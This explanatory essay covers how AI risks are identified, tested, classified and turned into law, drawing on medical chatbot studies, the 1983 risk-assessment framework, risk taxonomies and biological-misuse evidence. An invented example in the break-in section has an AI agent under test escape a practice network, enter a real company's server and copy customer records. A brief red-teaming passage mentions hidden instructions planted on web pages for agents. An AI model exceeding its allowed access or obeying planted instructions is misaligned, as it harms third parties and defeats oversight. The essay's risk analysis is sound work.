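# Identifying AI risks before regulating them: how risks are found, tested, ranked and written into law

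## What it means to identify an AI risk

Risk identification means finding and describing the harms a technology could cause, and how each could come about, before estimating their size. In AI policy this comes before regulation, at least in principle, because a legislature can only write a duty against a danger that someone has described. Researchers, companies and campaigners have warned of many dangers, including chatbots that invent facts, automated hacking, help for people who want to build biological weapons, forged intimate images, the loss of office jobs and systems that nobody can bring back under control. A parliamentary committee has a few months of hearings, a small staff and authority over only some of these matters. It receives the claims in no order of importance and cannot treat them all as equally urgent.

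Most of the dangers on a list of AI risks come from general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines this as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, write computer code and answer a question about chest pain. That breadth makes its risks hard to list. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays knows what the program is for and can test it on chest X-rays. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can likewise mostly specify in advance how a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures cannot be specified this way for the most capable AI systems, which people use in open-ended settings for purposes the developer never planned.

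### From hazard to harm: a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice

Suppose someone with a sudden, violent headache asks a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot recommends rest in a dark room. The cause is bleeding around the brain, and the person needs an ambulance. A hazard is something that could cause harm, and the hazard here is the chatbot's tendency to give unsafe medical answers. Physicians can measure that tendency directly by grading the answers. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a test in which a physician-led team put 222 primary care questions from patients to four public chatbots and graded all 888 answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Anthropic's Claude to 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama.

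The risk pathway is the chain of steps by which a hazard, such as an unsafe chatbot answer, leads to actual harm. In the headache example, the pathway is roughly that a person with a real illness asks the chatbot for advice, with or without enough detail, gets a wrong answer, believes it and acts on it, and no relative, pharmacist or doctor corrects the mistake in time.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the middle of that chain. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models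 did so in fewer than 34.5%. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of the information the model needed. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their final answer. The headache example also comes from this study. Two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, and one got the advice about the dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

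A test of the models alone would have missed nearly all of this. The control group also matters, because a chatbot's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds, depends on how well people manage without one. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. All three models are now old, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots, but the case for testing with real people doesn't depend on those figures.

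Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood is estimated by multiplying the probabilities of each step on the pathway to harm. For example, if a million people ask about a real illness and 5% of the answers are unsafe, which is the lower figure, 50,000 people receive an unsafe answer. Suppose one in ten of them follows it without checking, and one in a hundred of those comes to serious harm. With these two rates, which are invented for illustration, 50 people would be seriously harmed.

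1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 50 serious injuries

With the 13% chatbot, the total is 130. If half of the people follow the advice instead of a tenth, the total for the safer chatbot rises from 50 to 250. The guess about how many people follow the advice changes the total more than the choice between the best and worst chatbot in the test, and testing the chatbot alone provides no evidence for that guess.

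Severity is how bad a harm is when it occurs. Average error rates are a poor guide to it because they count a needless visit to the doctor and a missed emergency equally, so an assessor has to look at the two separately. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians under 16 sets of conditions. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but across all the emergencies it recommended care that was less urgent than the patient needed in 52% of cases. It directed people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

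### Assessing a risk and managing it

The medical example has so far covered only risk assessment, the factual judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A legislator who knew all this would still have to choose what to do. They could require a warning on every medical reply, or require companies to test chatbots on ordinary users before release, as Bean and colleagues recommend for healthcare. They could also ban chatbots from giving medical advice, or leave the matter alone because some users have no doctor to ask. This choice is risk management, and it depends on costs and values as well as the number of injuries.

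The division comes from the regulation of chemicals. During the 1970s, the US Congress passed several new health and environmental laws while laboratories were finding more suspect substances, and decisions about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde became bitter public disputes. Critics feared that policy preferences were distorting the science. Congress ordered a study, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* notes that the report is still called the "Red Book".

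Regulators in 1983 also faced a long list of possible risks. More than 70,000 chemicals were in commercial use, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone was actively considering about 3,500 in some way. Scientists had tested only about 7,000 of some five million known substances for their potential to cause cancer, and had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans. Most agencies had too few staff to assess chemicals thoroughly even when deciding which to look at first.

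The committee defined risk assessment as using "the factual base" to describe the health effects of exposure, and risk management as weighing policy alternatives and choosing one. It then divided assessment into four steps, which apply loosely to the chatbot.

| Step in the 1983 report | Question about a chemical | Rough counterpart for a medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does the substance cause a particular illness? | Does the chatbot give unsafe answers? |
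| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of illness change with the dose? | How does the chance of injury change with reliance on the answers? |
| Exposure assessment | How many people come into contact with it, and with how much? | How many people ask it medical questions, and how ill are they? |
| Risk characterization | How large is the harm overall, and how uncertain is that figure? | How many injuries of each kind result, and how uncertain is that figure? |

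Methods for testing chemicals fit AI imperfectly because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while a chemical stays the same from one test to the next.

Some reformers wanted to move assessment out of the regulatory agencies and into a separate organisation. The committee rejected this because separation would make assessors slower to respond to regulators' needs and would not address the basic weakness, which was sparse data. The committee asked instead for a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and deciding how to regulate them, with communication in both directions, and for written assessments that explain why the assessor chose one method of inference over another. The EPA soon endorsed the distinction for its own use, in 1984, and later relied on it in developing its risk assessment guidelines (EPA, 2015).

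### Where values enter the assessment

The committee believed that the factual side also involved policy. Its first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, gives an example in which scientists estimated the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. No experiment can observe an effect that rare, so they extrapolated from high doses using three mathematical models, which produced estimates of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninety-fold range. Where the science does not settle which model is right, an assessor may choose one because it is cautious. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader political and economic choices of risk management.

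Values enter even earlier, when someone decides what to count. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, note that in American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. Both figures are correct, and whether mining became safer depends on whether one is considering the nation's coal supply or the miners. Medical chatbots raise the same difficulty. If a company halves the rate of unsafe answers while use grows tenfold, each answer is half as likely to be unsafe, but the country has five times as many unsafe answers. The company will naturally report the rate, while a health ministry may care more about the total.

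How broadly an assessor defines the hazard also matters. A later National Academies report gives the example of choosing between studying dioxins, a narrow class of pollutants, and studying the thousands of chlorine compounds to which they belong. The broad definition puts a whole industry under scrutiny. Similarly, an assessor can study "wrong medical advice from chatbots" or "unreliable output from general-purpose AI", and the second choice extends the assessment to lawyers, programmers and every company that sells them a model. Someone also has to decide whether anxiety, needless appointments and the loss of a patient's trust in doctors count as harms, because measurement can't settle that question.

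Kunreuther and Slovic conclude from cases like these that there is no such thing as "objective risk", though they accept that dangers are real. They want the public to take part in assessment as well as in the decisions that follow. The coal example supports them on the choice of measure, but it does not show that the counts themselves are matters of opinion, since a miners' union and an energy ministry can agree on how many men died and how much coal was mined. The 1983 distinction is still useful as a discipline for assessors. An assessor who writes down which harms she counted, in what unit and under which assumptions lets the legislator disagree with the values without rejecting the facts.

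### From researchers' lists to laws

Modern lists of AI risks emerged between 2021 and 2023. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described 21 risks from language models in six groups, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. By 2023 attention had widened to catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an overview that year covering deliberate misuse, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape control. By identifying actors and pathways, these works made vague fears easier to examine. But Jackson and colleagues point out that most work on catastrophic AI risk has remained qualitative, with few methods for estimating how probable a scenario is or comparing it with others.

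Governments took up the subject jointly in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control, but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The summit led to a shared scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, and Yoshua Bengio chaired its January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The report contains no specific policy recommendations, so it counts as assessment under the distinction drawn in 1983. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. Further summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and in India in 2026.

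The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most capable models to assess risks, but Jackson and colleagues find that both laws largely leave open how to do it. The code of practice under the EU act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers do not yet agree on which methods qualify.

### The order of work

The path from a claimed danger to a law has nine steps, in logical order. The first six belong to risk assessment, deciding and legislating belong to risk management, and revising draws on both.

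1. Collect: academic researchers, companies and civil society groups describe possible harms, and teams such as the one behind the MIT AI Risk Repository gather the descriptions in one place.
2. Classify: researchers sort the collected risks into a taxonomy, a scheme of categories that exposes duplicates and gaps.
3. Test: developers, government institutes and independent scientists check whether the hazard exists and whether the pathway from it to harm holds up.
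4. Estimate: risk modellers and forecasters put figures or ranges on likelihood and severity.
5. Rank: panels of experts compare the risks with one another.
6. Summarise: scientific writing teams condense the evidence for governments and mark where it is weak.
7. Decide: ministers and legislators judge whether the evidence is enough to act on, or whether to wait for more at the price of possible harm in the meantime, a choice known as the evidence dilemma.
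8. Legislate: parliaments turn the decision into duties, and regulators fill in the detail.
9. Revise: regulators and researchers compare the list with what has since happened, and legislators amend the law where the two have come apart.

In practice, assessments skip steps and return to earlier ones, as the 1983 committee found with chemicals. The committee also noticed that different steps call for different assumptions. Worst-case assumptions are useful for deciding what to test next, because research should go to the most serious gaps, but they can mislead a regulator who is choosing between specific controls. An assessment can also end early. If a first look at a chemical suggested little or no risk, the agency could drop it until new data gave a reason to return. A legislator can likewise set aside a claimed AI danger if nobody can describe a plausible way it would cause harm, and spend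 staff time on the others.

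## Collecting and classifying the risks

Assessors usually start with existing lists of risks. To go beyond those lists, they can reason backwards from an attacker or a harm, attack a system to see how it fails, or work through the system's properties one by one. How they classify the risks affects what a government does about them.

### Ways to find a risk

A literature review is the easiest way to start. Researchers search for papers and reports, list the risks they find and sort them. This collects many risks quickly, but it can't find a risk that nobody has written about.

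Threat modelling starts with someone who wants to do damage, or with the damage itself, and works out the steps needed to cause it. Suppose criminals have locked a hospital's patient records and demanded a ransom. The analyst asks how they entered the network, what they had to know and which of those steps an AI system could have made easier. Security specialists keep catalogues to help with this, and one of the best known, MITRE ATT&CK, lists the techniques attackers use in practice. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use its entry on phishing as an example. Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or opening a harmful file. An assessor considering how AI would change it might think of a program that writes a different, convincing message to every employee of a company. Jackson and colleagues point out that the compilers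 of such catalogues assumed human attackers with fairly stable habits and did not allow for AI systems that carry out attacks by themselves.

In red teaming, testers play the attacker against a real system. They might try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or plant hidden instructions on a web page read by an AI agent, which is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Red teaming can find failures that no list contains. But it is weak evidence of safety, because when testers fail to make a model do something, they can't tell whether the model is unable to do it or they tried the wrong approach. Wisakanto and colleagues think testers will usually underestimate what a model can do.

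Their own method is a structured hazard analysis. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment, a technique that became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. The original technique combines the failure rates of a machine's parts, and nobody can divide a neural network that way. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore divide up the characteristics of the system and its surroundings, which they call aspects, and put them in four groups:

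- capabilities, meaning what the system can do, from recognising patterns to planning
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about software flaws, biology or human psychology
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as access to the internet
- impact domains, meaning where the harm occurs: to individuals, to society or to the biosphere

Each group divides into narrower groups, down to individual hazards. The framework gives only examples of these hazards, so assessors have to add the ones that fit the system they are assessing.

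To find those hazards, they start with a bottleneck analysis. They hold everything else fixed, raise one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, and look for harms that were not possible before. For example, a medical chatbot might only be able to talk. If its developer connects it to a pharmacy's ordering system, only its affordances change, but a wrong answer can now lead to a wrong prescription before the patient can question it.

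Assessors also look separately at harms from incompetence and harms from competence. A system that gives unsafe medical advice fails at something people want, while a chatbot that persuades pensioners to hand over their savings causes harm by succeeding. Ordinary measures such as accuracy detect failures, but harmful success is harder to anticipate, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect it to cause the larger harms. Finally, assessors look for aspects of a system that are dangerous in combination, such as knowledge of software flaws and an open internet connection.

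The method gives up depth for breadth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible for a first pass over a new system, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Two teams could start from the same four groups and identify quite different hazards.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that is probably the most thorough literature review of AI risks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe taking 1,725 risks from 74 documents, nearly all of which appeared after 2020.

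The main search, on 4 April 2024, covered Scopus, a large index of academic work, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. A document had to mention AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with citations and suggestions from experts, the search produced 17,288 documents. Two reviewers then screened titles and abstracts with a program that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising documents to the front of the queue. They stopped once 50 documents in a row had been irrelevant and some further conditions were met, leaving 9,343 documents unread.

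One of those conditions revealed that the search had missed one of four important papers the team had named in advance. The program had ranked it several thousand documents further down. The reviewers switched to a different model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. Other relevant papers may still be among the unread documents, but naming papers in advance gave the team a way to notice this omission.

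The reviewers read 91 documents in full, considered further papers found through citations and experts, and kept 43 in total. Later recommendations added another 31 by December 2025. The team wanted general classifications, so it left out even detailed studies of a single sector or a single kind of risk, such as biological weapons. It also left out documents that were not in English.

Five of the researchers then copied the risks in their original wording, with page numbers. A broad heading such as "privacy risks" became one entry, and a narrower risk beneath it, such as leaking sensitive information, became another. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap. The repository's 1,725 entries must therefore describe considerably fewer different risks.

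To sort the entries, the team started with an existing taxonomy and revised its categories where entries did not fit, until the categories stopped changing. Some of the source documents classified risks by cause and others by the resulting harm. The team could not combine the two approaches in one scheme, so it built two.

The causal taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each risk using three questions, which the team could answer for 1,480 of the entries.

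| Question | Answers and their share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | An AI system 42%, a human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unclear |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The team started the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by harm, from the categories that Weidinger and colleagues had drawn up for language models. Many entries did not fit these categories, mostly those about AI systems that fail or misbehave, attacks on AI systems, and governments' failure to control competition between developers, so the team added a seventh domain and some new subdomains. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper that covered 1,612 entries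 from 65 documents, counted how often each domain came up.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring private information; security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% | 46% |
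| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
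| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

A single researcher categorized each entry, discussing it with the others where necessary, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. Citing subdomains by name avoids confusion, because their numbers differ between versions. For example, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the 2026 paper but fraud on the project's website (the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

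### Counting mentions

Of the 65 documents, 63% mention unfair discrimination, the most common subdomain, followed by privacy (59%), cyberattacks and weapons (57%) and lack of capability or robustness (56%). Only 16% mention pollution of the information ecosystem. Multi-agent risks (those from AI systems interacting) appear in 5%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. In the 2026 version, which covers 74 documents, 7% mention multi-agent risks.

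Few lists of AI risks are close to complete. The average document in the 2026 version of the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. When the repository launched in 2024, Slattery said his team's findings suggested that there is no consensus on AI risks, although people may assume there is one (*MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks*, 2024).

The repository has no information about how likely or severe any of the risks is, so these figures don't show that discrimination, at the top, is a more serious risk than AI welfare, at the bottom. Counting mentions also can't show why a risk is common or rare in the literature. A risk may be common because it is easy to study, because it was in the news when many lists appeared, or because authors copied it from earlier lists. It may be rare because experts considered it and found it implausible, or because they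 never considered it.

The counts also depend on how finely authors divide a subject. Toxic content makes up 8% of entries but appears in only a third of the documents, while unfair discrimination makes up 6% of entries and appears in almost two-thirds. Some authors probably listed hate speech, violent material and pornography separately where others used a single entry. The search also brought in several taxonomies similar to the one by Weidinger and colleagues, which distorts the counts by including one way of looking at language models several times.

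Adding new sources also changes the figures. In the first edition, 51% of risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The 2026 figures are 42% and 38%, probably because the team added 31 documents in between. The percentages describe the risks listed in the collected documents, so the first edition's figures did not prove that machines cause most AI risks.

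The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist. A developer can go through the 24 subdomains during a design review, as Slattery and colleagues recommend, and check which ones its safety plan doesn't cover.

### Shorter schemes

Governments and standards bodies mostly work with shorter lists. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. Malicious use includes scams, forged intimate images, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and include damage to the labour market and to human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so an AI-assisted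 biological attack counts as malicious use in the report but as a systemic risk under the Act.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other assessments, such as one by a United Nations scientific panel. Discrimination and privacy, the two subjects that appear most often in the MIT repository's sources, are therefore outside the scope of the best-known scientific report on AI risk. A legislator who read only that report could easily conclude that they were left out because they matter less.

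The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a longer, ungrouped list. It appears in NIST's July 2024 profile of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, accompanies a general framework that organisations may follow voluntarily. It identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). One is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. NIST accepts that much of this information is already public, but worries that a language model could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it.

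BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* gives the other eleven in the wording of an April 2024 draft:

- confabulation, meaning that a model invents facts
- dangerous or violent recommendations
- data privacy
- environmental damage
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and AI systems work together
- information integrity
- information security
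- intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- toxicity, bias and homogenization
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts that come from other suppliers

The list mixes hazards such as confabulation, harms such as environmental damage, and possible sources of problems such as a supplier's component. A company can still use it as a checklist, but the twelve risks would be hard to rank against one another.

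Politics can also change a list of risks. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general framework, according to a notice on the web page of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction came from a policy document, the AI Action Plan, rather than a new risk assessment. The instruction does not mention the generative AI profile, which has entries on information integrity, bias and the environment.

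Catastrophic risks have their own taxonomies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists four sources of catastrophe, each with a different kind of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (structural), organisational risks from poor safety practices (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI system). The scheme draws attention to the conditions developers work under, which the safety report's three categories don't single out. But the four sources are not really separate, because a race can contribute to an accident or a rogue AI. Chin's review of this literature, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective" and instead describes each risk by seven attributes, including intent, the entity responsible and how far the harm reaches.

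### One break-in under each scheme

More than once in 2026, an AI agent broke into another company's server while its developer was testing it. In an invented example, a developer tells an agent to attack a practice server on a closed network, but an engineer has mistakenly left a connection to the internet open. The agent finds the connection, enters a real company's server and copies its customer records. The model is not yet on sale, nobody meant any harm, and nobody knows whether the agent had worked out that the server was real.

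| Scheme | Where the break-in could go | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; intentional or unintentional; before deployment | The agent, or the engineer |
| MIT domain taxonomy | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; cyberattacks | The people who trained the model, the people who tested it, or a hacker |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Malfunction, although the effect is a cyberattack | The developer |
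| NIST profile | Information security | The security staff of either company |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI, or organisational risk | The AI system, or the developer's managers |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Hacking skill, knowledge of software flaws, the open connection, and harm to the company and its customers | Everyone who controlled one of these |

Much of the disagreement comes from missing facts. If the agent knew the server was real and broke in anyway, "AI pursuing its own goals" is a fair description. If it thought the server was part of the exercise, the break-in is closer to a lack of robustness. Intent is also hard to classify in the causal taxonomy, because it depends on whose goal one considers. The agent may have been trying to enter the server, while its developer didn't expect it to.

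The safety report classifies cyberattacks as malicious use, but this case had no malicious user, which leaves malfunctions. If engineers noticed the traffic and shut the agent down within the hour, they regained control, so "unreliable system" describes the case better than "loss of control".

The label matters because it can affect which rule a regulator chooses. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI actions through technical standards. Under this suggestion, a regulator who blamed the engineer would require the developer to train its staff, while one who blamed the agent would set a standard for how models behave. The developer in the example probably needs both, because training alone would leave an agent that attacks whatever it can reach, and a standard for models alone would leave the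 network open.

Police who treat the event as an ordinary cyberattack may find nobody to charge, because criminal laws against hacking generally apply only to someone who meant to enter a system without permission. If the authorities treat it as a privacy breach, the first duty may fall on the company that was broken into, because many countries require the holder of stolen records to tell a regulator or its customers. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, so a developer might have considered the event under one heading, both or neither.

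A law that applies only after a company has put its product on the market would not cover this test. Only 13% of the entries in the MIT repository concern the period before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues warn that a heavy focus on later risks could hide dangers that arise during development.

This overlap is a fault only if the scheme hides it. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap and place each entry in the most relevant one to avoid counting it twice, which is reasonable for a database. But a regulator deciding what to do about a break-in loses information by picking one label. It would do better to write down what the agent, the engineer and the managers each did, then see which categories and laws apply. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap because the danger often lies in the connections between aspects.

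### Risks that nobody has listed

A new danger enters the MIT repository only after someone has described it, someone has included it in a general classification, and the team has found and accepted that classification. This can take years. Multi-agent risks are probably among those delayed, since most of the source documents focus on language models and few cover what happens when AI agents from different companies trade, negotiate or attack one another. The taxonomy has grown from 23 subdomains to 24 since the repository launched.

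Because of the language rule, the repository also omits dangers that researchers have described only in Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, although it includes a framework that Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing group Concordia AI published in English.

AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect, appears in only two of the 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues think it deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out that advanced systems are sentient. Someone who considers AI sentience absurd won't see its rarity as a gap. The repository can show that the subject is rare, but it can't settle that disagreement.

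Records of real incidents can partly make up for these gaps because they show harms that list-makers did not foresee. The newest additions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) include one classification based on 499 incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots. The same group has since built a tool, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. It can also help with the gaps, since researchers can use it to look for categories with many incidents and few laws.

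Incidents can't reveal harms that have not happened yet, so assessors have to find those by reasoning from the system itself, as in a bottleneck analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues treat the MIT repository as a source of ideas and tell assessors to add hazards identified by specialists, by the people affected and through AI-assisted brainstorming that a human has checked.

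## Testing whether a risk is credible

Lists of risks include both dangers that have already hurt people and dangers that someone has only imagined. Before estimating the size of a risk, an assessor has to check that the hazard exists and that each step between it and the harm could happen. The claim that AI could help people make biological weapons is a good case study because researchers have tested it in many ways and still disagree about whether it is true.

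### Kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | A pathway to harm makes sense, and depends on certain facts | Whether those facts are true |
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do under test conditions | Whether people could get the same help from it, and what they would do with it |
| Laboratory demonstration | A step on the pathway is possible | How often that step happens elsewhere |
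| Controlled uplift trial | How much better people do at a task with AI than without it | Whether anyone will attempt the harm, and how other people or newer models would do |
| Field data | Some people have tried | How many attempts nobody noticed, and whether AI made a difference |

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic skills. Many people are reassured by the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice. The paper disputes this on behalf of a team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Their argument is informed opinion, not proof, but it is useful because other researchers can check it by watching beginners try to learn those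 skills.

Capability evaluations are the most common kind of test. In one, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a laboratory demonstration. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how researchers had models write laboratory instructions, graded the instructions on a ten-point scale and then confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. This shows that AI can write usable instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them.

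An uplift trial measures the difference AI makes to people's performance. It works like a drug trial: researchers give AI to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. Without the second group, the trial can't measure that difference. For example, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's internal finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. Some novices can also succeed without one, so the statement alone doesn't show how much the model helped.

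Field data come from real use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the case studies concern biological research that could have aided weapons development, and Anthropic banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These cases are evidence that people ask for such help, but they can't show how common the requests are, because a company sees only the misuse it detects among its own users. The users were also researchers, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI could turn a beginner into a threat.

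### Capability and risk

The virology test shows that o3 answers hard questions well. For those answers to contribute to an attack, someone would have to want to cause mass harm, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work correctly and avoid being caught. The test measures none of this. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that assessors have to describe how harm would come about through people and institutions, as well as measuring capabilities.

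Bean and colleagues found the same problem with medical chatbots, which did far better alone than when members of the public used them. Capability tests, like red teaming, can also underestimate a model, and AISI acknowledges that its own tests may. A model may do better once someone connects it to other software or learns how to prompt it.

Uplift is only part of a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely given that result. Although this estimate is only a judgment, it suggests that they expected other obstacles to prevent much of the effect. A very small probability is also still small after doubling, although the harm could be enormous.

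### Working out marginal risk

A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads has told its user something that any library could, so it adds little marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk in a 2024 paper on openly released models. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
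3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the comparison as a formula. For each pathway, the formula multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. It does this once with AI and once without it, then subtracts the second result from the first.

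marginal risk = (attempts × chance of success × harm) with AI − (attempts × chance of success × harm) without AI

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals try to lock the records of 200 hospitals a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs £1 million. The yearly loss without AI is £10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 6%, the loss becomes £18 million, but only the £8 million increase is AI's marginal risk. If the hospitals also use AI to find and repair their weak points, and the success rate falls to 4%, the loss is £12 million and the marginal risk is £2 million.

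The estimated harm also depends on how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor that they set at 1 for a model anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only selected customers have access, and it may be higher if people can download the model, because they can copy it, retrain it and remove its safety features.

Comparing a new model with those already available can put its risk in proportion, but it can also hide risk that builds up over several releases. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework makes its risk assessment depend partly on what other companies do. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if five successive releases each raise the success rate of some attack by 10% relative to the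 one before, the rate rises by 61% in total, even though each increase looks small. An assessor can avoid missing this by comparing each release with both the latest rival model and a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI.

### Biological misuse: from 2024 to 2025

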